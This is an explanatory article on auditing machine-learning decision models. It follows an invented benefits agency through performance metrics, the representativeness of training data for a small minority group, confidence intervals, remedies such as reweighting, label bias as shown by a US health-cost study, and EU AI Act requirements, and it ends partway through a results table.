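# What an audit of a machine-learning decision system should examine: training data, model and outputs

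## What does an audit of a learned decision model examine?

Many organisations use models learned from past cases to help make decisions about people. Employers use them to rank applicants, hospitals to order patients by urgency, banks to estimate who will repay a loan, and tax and benefits offices to choose which files to investigate. A decision model here means any model learned from past cases whose score or class is used in a decision about a person, whether or not a human makes the final decision. In an audit, someone other than the people who built the system examines it against stated criteria and reports a finding.

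Auditing such a model differs from auditing older software. Daniel Lambauer of the National Audit Office, which audits public spending in the UK, explains that a traditional algorithm produces results from built-in rules. Those rules are usually open to view, and public auditors are used to checking them. A machine-learning model develops its rules from data, and an outsider cannot always tell what they will be. An auditor therefore learns fairly little from reading the code, and also needs to examine the past cases the model learned from and what it does with new ones.

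### From past cases to a decision

A hypothetical benefits agency pays some wrongful claims, meaning claims for money the claimant was not entitled to, but has too few investigators to check every claim. It has records of 20,000 claims that its staff investigated in earlier years, of which the investigators judged 2,000 (10%) to be wrongful. Each record holds inputs, which are what the agency knew when the claim arrived, such as household size and declared income. It also holds a label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict, which here is either "wrongful" or "correct".

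The developers give 16,000 of these records, the training data, to a fitting program. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's scores match the labels as closely as the method allows. The fitted model is a formula that turns the inputs of any claim, old or new, into a score between 0 and 1.

The other 4,000 records are held-out data, which the developers keep out of all fitting and tuning and use after the model is finished to estimate how it will do on new claims. Beckstrom, in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, warns that performance figures will most likely be inflated if the same data are used to both build and check a model. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, describe a three-way split into training, validation and test sets, and want the auditor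 to confirm that no test data slipped into the earlier stages. In the invented agency, all tuning uses only the 16,000 records.

Then the agency picks a threshold, say 0.3. New claims that score 0.3 or more go to an investigator, and the rest go straight to payment. The investigator still has to decide whether a claim is wrongful, so the score, the sorting of claims and the final decision are separate.

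The agency's data also underrepresent one minority group. Its members make up 8% of claimants but only 2% of the 20,000 rows (400 claims), because one office kept its records on paper and nobody typed them in.

Suppose the finished model sorts the 4,000 held-out claims like this:

| | Flagged for investigation | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Correct claims | 360 | 3,240 | 3,600 |
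| Total | 600 | 3,400 | 4,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of wrongful claims that the model flags (240 out of 400, or 60%). The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags (360 out of 3,600, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrongful (240 out of 600, or 40%). An agency worried about lost money will look at the true positive rate, an honest claimant will look at the false positive rate, and the investigators who review the flagged files will mostly notice precision.

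Plain accuracy, the share of all claims the model sorts correctly, is a poor guide here. The model gets 3,480 of 4,000 claims right, or 87%, while a rule that never flags a claim would get 90%.

Precision depends on how common wrongful claims are. All 4,000 held-out claims come from files that somebody thought worth investigating, so wrongful claims are probably rarer among new claims. If 2% of new claims are wrongful, and the model still flags 60% of wrongful claims and 10% of correct ones, then out of 10,000 new claims it flags 120 of the 200 wrongful ones and 980 of the 9,800 correct ones. Precision drops from 40% to about 11%, even though the model is the same.

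All of these figures also change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more wrongful claims and sends more honest people to an investigator. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes the scores without using a threshold, as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a wrongful claim, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The held-out data contain 400 × 3,600 = 1.44 million such pairs, and an AUC of 0.80 would mean that the wrongful claim has the higher score in 80% of them (ties count as half). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. A model can have a good AUC and a badly placed threshold, so an auditor wants both kinds of figure.

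### What makes it an audit, and who does it

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled understanding of what an algorithmic audit is, and notes that laws and policies may use the term for anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous review by independent bodies with access to the data. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, give a stricter definition, which they used to sort 341 academic studies. Under this definition, an audit needs an assessor who is operationally separate from the engineering team, a specific target, explicit expectations, and the aim of holding someone to account. The agency's developers are therefore not auditing when they compute the table above, even though an auditor might compute the same table. A researcher who trains a hypothetical model to study bias in general is not auditing either, because there is no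 real target.

The expectations have to be checkable. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) defines audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions on which an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion from the evidence obtainable in the audit. An auditor could therefore use "the model flags no more than 12% of correct claims" as a criterion, but not "the model is fair". An audit also requires an accountable actor, such as a developer, vendor or public agency, which *Data Patching* (2026) lists alongside an object to examine and some way of observing how inputs relate to outputs. If the benefits agency had bought its model from a vendor, the auditor would have to establish early on which of the two was responsible for what.

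Sources use conflicting names for auditors. Birhane and colleagues call a consultancy hired by the developer an internal auditor, because it has a contract with the target. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it an external auditor, *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls it a second-party auditor, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reports that some would call it a third party. *Outsider Oversight* adds that scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profits is not conventionally considered auditing. That convention seems too narrow, because a newspaper that tests a named system against a stated standard and publishes the result meets the definition of an audit. Since the labels conflict, it is simplest to say who the auditor is and who pays.

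Internal auditors work for the organisation they audit. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, write that internal auditors are close to the system and can question colleagues directly, and cite a 2015 internal review at Amazon that stopped the deployment of a discriminatory résumé screener. However, the organisation can keep the results private or publish only the favourable ones.

Commissioned auditors are outsiders who work under a contract, which typically sets the scope of the audit. They may get extensive access. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit carried out in 2019 and 2020 for a Latin American ministry, which examined a model that estimates risks to children. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditors got broad access to data on 3.9 million children, with 280 variables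 from seven administrative sources. The paper describes this kind of funder-led inspection as rare. Farley and Lansang point out that hired auditors are under pressure because they want repeat business from the client.

Regulators and public audit offices have official authority. Norway's national audit office, for example, has assessed four AI systems used by public bodies, one of them in medical diagnosis. Regulators can also support audits done by others. *Algorithmic audit*, a paper from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, suggests that they might approve third-party auditors and make sure those auditors get sufficient access.

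Outsiders such as journalists, academics and campaign groups can choose their own targets without permission, but they often have to work from what they can see. They are also easy to shut out. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising, saying they had broken its terms of service. How much a lack of access matters depends on the question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating the gap between two groups.

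### Data, model and outputs

An audit examines three things. The first is the training data, including the past cases, how they got into the set, and what their labels record. The second is the model, which includes the fitted formula and its parameters, along with how its developers chose and tested it. The third is the outputs, which are the scores, the sorting based on them, and the decisions people then make.

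*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) is the most detailed published guide to what an audit should examine. Galdon Clavell wrote it for the expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, the EU body that brings together national privacy regulators, but the views in it are her own. The checklist covers eight steps where bias can enter: from the world to data, from data to a population, from the population to a sample, from the sample to variables and their values, from those to patterns, from patterns to predictions, from predictions to decisions, and from decisions back to the world.

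At the benefits agency, the chain starts with people's actual circumstances, which the claim form captures only in part. The sample of 20,000 investigated claims then leaves out the paper files, and somebody chooses which facts about a household become variables. The fitting program finds patterns and turns them into scores only after these steps. An investigator reads a score and acts on it, and a family may lose its income for some months, which can change what it puts on the next form.

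Only two of the eight links, variables to patterns and patterns to predictions, are inside the model. Four come before it and two after, so most of Galdon Clavell's method covers what happens before and after the model runs. She also distinguishes the model from the system (all the technology around it, including the screens people use) and from the process (the whole path of a case up to the decision and its use). Auditing the agency's scores is not enough to audit its process, because investigators may clear flagged cases without checking them or treat every flag as proof.

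Other guides divide the same material differently. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint white paper on auditing machine learning in 2020. The German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, presents it on its page *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* as the first internationally agreed one for public administration. Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian office's innovation lab, summarised it under project management and governance, data, and model development. In *Algorithm Auditing*, Lang and Blaavand of the Smith Institute, a British mathematics consultancy, propose five layers: data, validation testing, stress testing, implementation and future proofing. The lawyers Farley and Lansang use data, model and deployment. Brand and colleagues, writing for national audit offices, use input, algorithm and output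 layers.

| Guide | Data | Model | Outputs and use | Beyond the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galdon Clavell | World to variables | Variables to predictions | Predictions to decisions, and back to the world | Purpose, responsibilities, legal basis |
| Beckstrom, on the white paper | Quality, separate test data, use of personal data | Documentation, comparison with other models, fairness | No heading of their own | Project management and governance |
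| Lang and Blaavand | Bias, coverage, edge cases | Validation testing, stress testing | Implementation: speed, access, handling of unsuitable inputs | Future proofing: retraining, outside changes |
| Farley and Lansang | Bias, relevance, privacy | Explainability, performance | Deployment | Law and governance, under deployment |
| Brand and colleagues | Input layer | Algorithm layer | Output layer | IT infrastructure, which they set aside |

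The guides agree on data and model but differ on fairness and on what happens once the model is in use. Beckstrom places fairness under model development. Lang and Blaavand treat bias as a property of the data, and none of their five layers includes a comparison of results between groups. Galdon Clavell recognises that an inspector may not be able to examine all eight links, so she sets a minimum: define the protected groups, test the outputs, examine the training data and apply fairness metrics. These steps would reveal that the agency's paper files were missing, but they don't include a check for whether the model had memorised its training claims.

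The *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, from the Office of the Auditor General of Norway, instead groups its questions by principle. Equal treatment includes whether the data represent the people the model will be used on, while robustness and security includes the use of separate test data and comparison with other models. The office rates each answer low, medium or high, counts these as 0, 0.5 and 1, and reports a percentage for each principle. The percentages make systems easy to compare, but they can hide a serious failure. With ten questions under one principle, a model whose developers tested it on its own training data could still score 90%. The percentage could also be mistaken for a pass mark, which it is not meant to be, since the office accepts that a low rating may be good enough for some systems.

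Audits can also cover different stages of a system's life. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide* of May 2026 covers an application's planning, development and operation. The National Audit Office and the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have produced a catalogue with separate areas for evaluation before launch, control of later changes, and live monitoring. Checks after launch are useful because a model that passed every test at launch can get worse as claimants and rules change. Legislators sometimes choose a single object to audit. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires yearly bias audits that compare success rates by sex and race, which *The argument for holistic AI audits* classes as an outcome audit.

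### The scope statement

With so little agreement on headings, a phrase like "we audited the model" tells a reader almost nothing. What helps is a written scope, agreed before any testing starts. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, put this in the planning phase and want both sides to know in advance which standards apply, what evidence the auditor will collect, which tests will follow and whom the auditor will interview. For a decision model the statement should fix at least six things. For the invented agency it might read:

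| Item | Entry for the benefits audit |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3 of the scoring model, with its threshold of 0.3 |
| Decision | Whether a claim goes to an investigator |
| Population | Everyone who claims the benefit, with separate figures for the minority group |
| Period | The years behind the 20,000 past claims, and the first six months of live scoring |
| Tests | Representativeness, labels, overfitting (learning quirks of the training cases), comparison with alternatives, unfamiliar data, group differences, outliers |
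| Thresholds of concern | Precision below 30% on held-out claims; a false positive rate more than five percentage points higher in the minority group than among other claimants |

The version matters because retraining changes the model, even if the interface stays the same. Galdon Clavell would have the auditor look for a name or code, a version number, a version history with the training parameters, and a digital signature over the whole package, so that nobody can swap the files unnoticed. The decision matters because errors that are tolerable when the model only selects cases for closer review may be intolerable when the same score stops a payment. She acknowledges that her method is limited because an audit starts from an existing system and does not prompt anyone to ask whether that system should exist.

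The population entry is the one the agency could get wrong without noticing. If the statement defined the population as "claims in the investigation database", it would leave out the paper office, and checking the data against that population would reveal nothing missing.

A threshold of concern is the value at which a test result becomes a finding. It is separate from the 0.3 threshold that sorts claims. Birhane and colleagues found expectations ranging from a vague set of AI principles to the exact four-fifths rule in hiring, which raises a warning when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most selected group's. The running example in the Swiss guide, a recruitment tool, illustrates why exactness helps. The tool is supposed to pre-select at least 90% of applications correctly, but the finished model reaches 85% accuracy on a separate test set, goes into operation, and triggers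 an alarm only below 80%. If the three percentages measure the same thing, the tool went into operation below its target, and an auditor who had not decided beforehand which number counts could report either a pass or a failure.

The main reason to write the thresholds down first is that, as Farley and Lansang warn, a company without outside standards can investigate only certain parts of its model, or adopt whatever standard the model already meets, and announce that it passed. But an auditor who may run only the listed tests cannot follow up a surprise. Benbouzid and colleagues let auditors add their own tests when the planned ones are badly thought through, and accept that this makes audits harder to compare. A dated amendment to the scope that gives the reason for the change mostly resolves these problems.

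The statement should also list what the audit leaves out and why, so that readers can dispute the reasons. Benbouzid and colleagues skipped data management in one of their two pilots, which audited a tool that helps engineers calibrate a safety component, because that part belonged to older infrastructure that had already received substantial scrutiny. Some of the data and models from development were also no longer accessible. They coloured in a diagram of the system's life cycle to show which steps they had examined, and suggest reading it as a measure of "audit coverage". The Swiss office likewise requires auditors to record in the audit plan which risk areas they chose and why.

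Finally, the data must include enough cases to support the thresholds. If the held-out claims have the same make-up as the whole set, 80 of the 4,000 come from the minority group, and about 72 of those are correct. At a false positive rate of 10%, the model wrongly flags seven of these 72 people. Four more wrong flags would push the rate past 15%, which would count as an audit finding. The sample is this small because of the files that stayed on paper.

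## Does the training data represent the people the model will judge?

The invented agency's minority group makes up 8% of claimants but only 2% of its 20,000 past claims. Nearly anyone would call those data unrepresentative, but people would agree less on how to make them representative, because the word has several meanings. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) examines how 108 papers used the idea when introducing new data sets at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. Of these, 66 referred to the variety of cases in their data, 15 referred to a match with a population's proportions, and 10 just asserted that the data were representative. A paper could use the idea in more than one way.

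### Three meanings that can conflict

In a proportional data set, each group has the same share as in the population, so 1,600 of the agency's 20,000 records would come from the minority group instead of 400. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call this reflection. They use coverage to mean having enough cases of every relevant kind of person, in whatever proportions. If half the records came from the minority group, the data would cover that group very well but would be a poor reflection of the claimants.

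"Representative" can also mean matched to the intended use, with records from the same sort of people, period and decision as the cases the model will score. Even if the agency typed in every paper file, its records would not meet this standard, because they cover only claims that somebody chose to investigate, and the model will score all claims. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, warn that a good result on held-out data can hide this problem. Developers normally pick those data at random from the same records, so the result only shows that the model works on similar records.

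Data that once represented a population can also stop representing it as conditions change. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and defended this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Chasalow and Levy recount that campaigners replied that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent the future, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed. An auditor can test the first objection by comparing old records with recent ones, but no improvement in the data would answer the second.

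Chasalow and Levy also point out that researchers use "representation bias" for two different faults. In the first, the sample's proportions are wrong. In the second, the proportions are right, but a small group still gets a worse model because the sample has too few of its members to learn from. Deliberately collecting extra cases from the small group helps with the second fault but creates the first. Auditors therefore have to specify which fault a criterion tests for.

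### How many cases a small group needs

About 8 of the minority group's 80 held-out claims are wrongful. Suppose the model flags 5 of the 8. Its detection rate (true positive rate) for this group is then 62.5%, slightly better than the 60% for all claimants.

With eight cases, this figure could easily be luck. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For small counts the Wilson interval is a good choice:

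(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.625 and n = 8, the midpoint is 0.584 and the interval extends 0.279 to each side, from about 31% to 86%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for samples this small. If the model had caught all eight wrongful claims, the simple formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying no uncertainty, while Wilson's would run from 68% to 100%.

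| Held-out claims | Wrongful | Flagged | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group now: 80 | 8 | 5 | 31% to 86% |
| Minority group at its 8% share: 320 | 32 | 20 | 45% to 77% |
| Minority group, larger sample: 900 | 90 | 54 | 50% to 70% |
| Other claimants: 3,920 | 392 | 235 | 55% to 65% |

Even a perfectly proportional sample might not show whether the model misses more than half of the wrongful claims in the minority group. To estimate the miss rate to within about ten percentage points, the auditor needs about 90 wrongful claims, which means about 900 held-out claims from the group. The agency's whole data set contains fewer than half that many claims from the group. The auditor could ask for more of the group's records to be held out, but that would leave fewer for training the model.

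Correct claims are more common, so the estimate of the false positive rate is a little more precise. The model wrongly flagged 7 of the 72 correct minority claims, which still gives an interval of about 5% to 19%. That range includes the audit's threshold of concern, about 15%, so the data cannot show whether the true rate is above it.

### Testing the data

These tests need access to the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defines black-box access as letting an auditor submit inputs and see outputs, which doesn't directly show who was in the training set. Galdon Clavell has the inspector ask whether the developer documented its data sources and has a policy of keeping a sample of training data for audits. If that sample were a random 1,000 of the agency's records, it would contain about 20 from the minority group, which is enough to notice that the share is low but too few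 for anything else.

**Comparing shares with an outside reference.** Suppose an auditor expects 1,600 minority records and finds 400. Random selection would typically move the expected number by about 38 in either direction, so chance cannot explain a gap of 1,200. With this many records, however, even a harmless gap can be statistically significant, such as finding 1,500 records instead of 1,600, so the auditor should also report the size of the gap. For quantities such as income or age, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest comparing whole distributions. Comparing averages is not enough, because two groups can have the same average income but very different numbers of poor people. One measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of claimants but only 18% of the training records have incomes under some amount,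 the statistic is at least 0.12.

The result can depend on which reference population the training data is compared with. A census counts all residents, but the mix of people who claim a benefit may be very different. The agency's best reference is therefore its full register of claimants, including those at the paper office. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems (2021)*, nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative when the distribution of the population is unknown. It also matters who defined the reference. Chasalow and Levy describe a famous 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, whose researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life but left the city's Black residents out of their results.

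A group can look large enough to test until the auditor divides it by another attribute. If half of the 400 minority records are women's, and a tenth of those women are over 60, the data set has only 20 older minority women. About four of them would be in the held-out data, probably with no wrongful claim among them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard had the same problem with US census data for California, which they divided by three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories into 54 cells. Native Americans were 0.9% of the 195,665 people, so a proportional sample of 31,306 would include about 280 of them, spread over six combinations of age and sex. The auditor should list the cells that are too small to test, because omitting them gives the impression that they passed.

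An audit should compare how often fields are missing in each group's records. Suppose declared income is blank in 5% of the majority's records and 30% of the minority's. If the developers drop incomplete records, only 280 of the 400 minority records remain, and the group's share falls from 2% to about 1.5%. If they fill the blanks with the average income instead, the model learns from minority records in which 30% of the incomes are invented. Either way, the damage happens after collection, so the auditor has to count records in the file used to fit the model as well as in the agency's database.

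The auditor refits the model with 40, 80, 160 and then all 320 of the minority records in the training data, keeping the other 15,680 fixed, and plots each version's error on minority claims it was not trained on. More minority records would probably help if the error still falls clearly between 160 and 320, but probably not if the curve is flat. Eight wrongful claims are too few for this test, so the auditor should use a measure that draws on every record, such as the average distance between score and label, and repeat the test over many random splits of the data.

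Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, give a formula for such curves:

error for group g ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the total. The first term shrinks as the number of cases from the group grows, and the second shrinks as cases are added from any group. The last term, δ, is error that more data of the same sort will not remove. All the constants can differ between groups. If σ² is large and the exponent p is high, the model needs data from the group itself, but if σ² is near zero, records from other people are nearly as useful.

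### How the group mix affects accuracy

The best-known evidence of unequal performance is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. They used a new set of photographs that was better balanced by sex and skin type than existing sets. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Overall accuracy on standard test sets had hidden this gap because most of the faces in them were lighter-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru could not examine the companies' training data, so the study did not establish that the makeup of that data caused the errors. Rolf and colleagues report that companies later collected more data on the affected groups to reduce these errors, and often raised their overall accuracy as well, which suggests that the training data played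 a part.

Rolf and colleagues tested how the mix of groups in the training data affects error, using five data sets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin images from older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, records of online students with more or less education, and census records of men and women. For each, they kept the number of training cases fixed, varied one group's share from 0 to 100%, and repeated the experiment ten times. Overall error barely changed over the middle of the range, even where the errors for individual groups changed a lot. It rose sharply at some extremes, such as when older patients supplied less than 20% of the skin images. A developer who checks only overall error could choose a mix that is bad for one group without noticing.

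Under their formula, if every group has the same σ and p, the training mix with the lowest error *for the whole population* gives small groups more than their proportional share. Each group's ideal share is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). For the agency's 8% group, that means about 23% of the training records if p = 1, and about 12% if p = 0.2, roughly the value Rolf and colleagues found for older patients' skin images. These percentages are illustrations, because σ and p often differed between groups in the real data. They still undermine the argument that a small group deserves few records because it contributes little to total error.

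Sampling for coverage can also make predictions less accurate overall. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained models to predict Californians' incomes from samples of equal size, some proportional and some drawn to favour unusual people. The proportional samples gave a squared error of 0.792, almost the same as a model trained on five times as much data. One coverage method raised the error to 0.832, about 5% more, but reduced a measure of the divergence between predictions for White and Native American residents from 0.24 to 0.16. Another raised the error by only about 1%, but reduced the divergence only to 0.21. More similar predictions are not necessarily more accurate, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard did not report the error for Native Americans separately.

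More recent work suggests that the mix of groups sometimes hardly matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured handwritten digits. They took models already trained for the task on a random part of each data set and trained them further on 11 mixes, in which one group's share of the cases ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Every mix had the same number of cases, and they averaged the results over nine runs.

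The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this further training included any, but the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had been trained on none from that source. Alloula and colleagues checked whether the groups that benefited were those with few cases in the original training, those on which the model had initially done badly, or those with an uneven split of labels, but none of these explanations held consistently. They also cite studies in which more images of women did not improve a model's performance on women, including a 2025 study by Čevora and colleagues on outlining organs in medical scans.

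Their explanation is based on the numbers a neural network computes internally from each case before it gives an answer. If two groups' cases with the same label produce similar internal numbers, the network can apply what it learned from one group to the other. If the numbers are far apart, it needs examples of both. They measured this distance on a scale from 0 to 1 and proved a limit for models in which only the final layer changes. If the distance is at most ε, switching between two mixes of the groups in the training data can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it changes overall accuracy. This guarantee is often weak. The distance between digits under and over five was 0.17, so a group's accuracy could still change by 34 percentage points more than overall accuracy. The real data sets provide stronger evidence, because groups that were further apart were also more sensitive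 to the mix.

The researchers then tried two large models built for X-ray images. As expected from the distances, balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, while balancing by the type of image raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points. Effects were up to ten times steeper when they retrained whole networks or started from scratch, which is closer to the agency's situation. They also only swapped cases within a fixed total, so they did not test the effect of adding new ones. Alloula and colleagues warn that organisations could misuse such results to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups, and that insensitivity to a crude division such as white and non-white does not show that ethnicity is irrelevant.

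For a small model like the agency's, an auditor can run the experiment by fitting one version with the minority records and another with the same number of other records in their place. This takes little computing time. But the test set is again too small, since the auditor could not detect a ten-point difference between the two versions from eight wrongful claims.

### Remedies

Collecting more real cases is the only remedy that improves both the training data and the test. The agency would need about 1,300 more minority records to bring the group to 8%, and it could start with the paper files. A paper file is useful only if investigators examined the claim, because otherwise it has no label. But Rolf and colleagues note that targeted collection can burden a group with extra surveillance or bypass its consent, and Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop titled "Please Don't Include Us".

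When data are limited, a pilot sample can help plan how many cases to collect from each group. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, fitting their formula to the pilot sample and using it to plan the next collection. On average, the plan gave a lower error for the worse-off group than either equal or proportional collection, with no loss overall. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a collection of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%. A pilot can support a decision to collect more from a group, but one pilot of this size is a poor basis for an exact quota.

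Reweighting makes existing records count for more. To restore the population's proportions, the agency would give each minority record a weight of 4 (8% divided by 2%) and each other record a weight of 0.94. The 320 minority records in training would influence the model as much as 1,280 unweighted records, but they would still describe only 320 claims, and any odd record among them would count four times. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting helped most when a group's share was very small, but never as much as having a good mix in the first place. It made little difference for the student and census data, and made the book-review model worse. On the two image tasks, training the model to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst worked better than reweighting.

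An alternative is to add group membership as an input, so that the model can learn a separate pattern for each group. Rolf and colleagues found that this could make errors worse for groups with very few cases, probably because the model had too little data to learn their pattern well.

Synthetic cases are artificial records that resemble real ones. SMOTE, a common method, creates a new record at a point between two similar real ones. This can stop the fitting program from ignoring a small group, but if claimants at the paper office differ from the 400 people already on file, the new records won't show how. Synthetic cases also don't belong in the main test of a group's error rate, because they would measure how well the model handles generated claimants, not real ones. Reweighting doesn't narrow the 31% to 86% interval either, because the sample still has only eight wrongful claims.

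Sometimes more data on a minority group will not help, even when the model predicts poorly for that group. Accuracy for the group may have already stopped improving as records were added, or the data may not include the facts that matter for its members. The labels may also be wrong more often for this group, in which case more records with the same errors will reinforce the model's mistakes.

### When nobody recorded who belongs to the group

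This assumes the auditor knows which records belong to the minority group. Many organisations never ask about ethnicity, religion or disability, some deliberately. The auditor might then survey a sample of claimants, link the records to another register, or guess membership from surnames and addresses.

Guessing works badly for small groups. Suppose a surname method recognises 90% of minority claimants and wrongly includes only 2% of the others. Among the agency's 20,000 records, it would pick out 360 of the 400 minority claimants and 392 of the 19,600 others, so more than half of the people it picked out would not belong to the minority. The group's share would appear to be 3.8% instead of 2%, and any difference in the model's error rates would look smaller because the comparison would mix the two groups. Auditors can partly correct for this if they know how often the method errs, which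 requires a sample of people whose membership they have established. A voluntary survey of a few hundred claimants would be enough, as long as the people who decline to answer aren't too different from the rest.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must also limit re-use of the data, keep them secure, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The permission also covers providers and deployers of other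 AI systems. The EU's data protection bodies had pressed for the "strictly necessary" condition in January 2026, while the proposal was under discussion, according to the National Law Review.

Because of the duty to delete, an auditor who arrives after the correction cannot recount the groups. The agency should therefore keep dated totals for each group, including the number of errors, in a form that identifies nobody.

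### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the people or groups on whom the system is intended to be used. Providers must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate. They must document where the data came from, assess whether they have enough suitable data, examine it for possible biases, and identify gaps and ways to address them.

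The wording touches on all three meanings of "representative" but puts the most emphasis on a match with the intended use, because it repeatedly refers to purpose and setting. The agency's paper office is clearly a gap that a provider must identify. It is harder to say whether 400 minority records are enough, because the article sets no minimum number or share.

These duties under Article 10 do not apply yet, although the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, has passed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, gives the postponed start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives three examples of high-risk uses: CV-sorting software, credit scoring and certain systems that control access to essential public services.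 A model that helps decide whether people receive a benefit could well be among them, and the agency would then have until December 2027 to comply.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one such standard for AI systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The agency and its auditor would therefore have to choose their own figure for "sufficiently representative", such as the 900 held-out minority claims needed to estimate the detection rate to within ten points.

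## Do the labels measure what the decision is about?

Suppose the benefits agency finds those 900 minority claims, and its data now cover every group well. The model could still learn the wrong thing if the labels record something other than what the agency cares about. Held-out data won't expose the problem, because their labels have the same fault.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the term "label bias" for a label that is a biased stand-in for the ideal target, and asks reviewers to check whether the stand-in is appropriate. Developers can sincerely believe that it is and be mistaken.

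### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial models to help pick the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used model at a large academic hospital. They had the model's inputs, label and scores, along with the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

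The model used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year. Race was not among its inputs. To test it, the researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. If H is health and R is the score, the absence of bias means that

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

so average health at any given score is the same in both groups. It wasn't. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at equal scores.

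The difference nearly vanished when the researchers compared costs instead of health. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who checked the model only against its label, cost, would have passed it. The two comparisons differ because Black patients' care cost about $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

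The study's best-known figure is that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This correction was a simulation, and did not involve a new label or a new model. The researchers compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but changing the label had a smaller effect when the researchers tried it. They trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, each with a different label, and tested them on the rest. These are the results for the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

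| Label | Black share of those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
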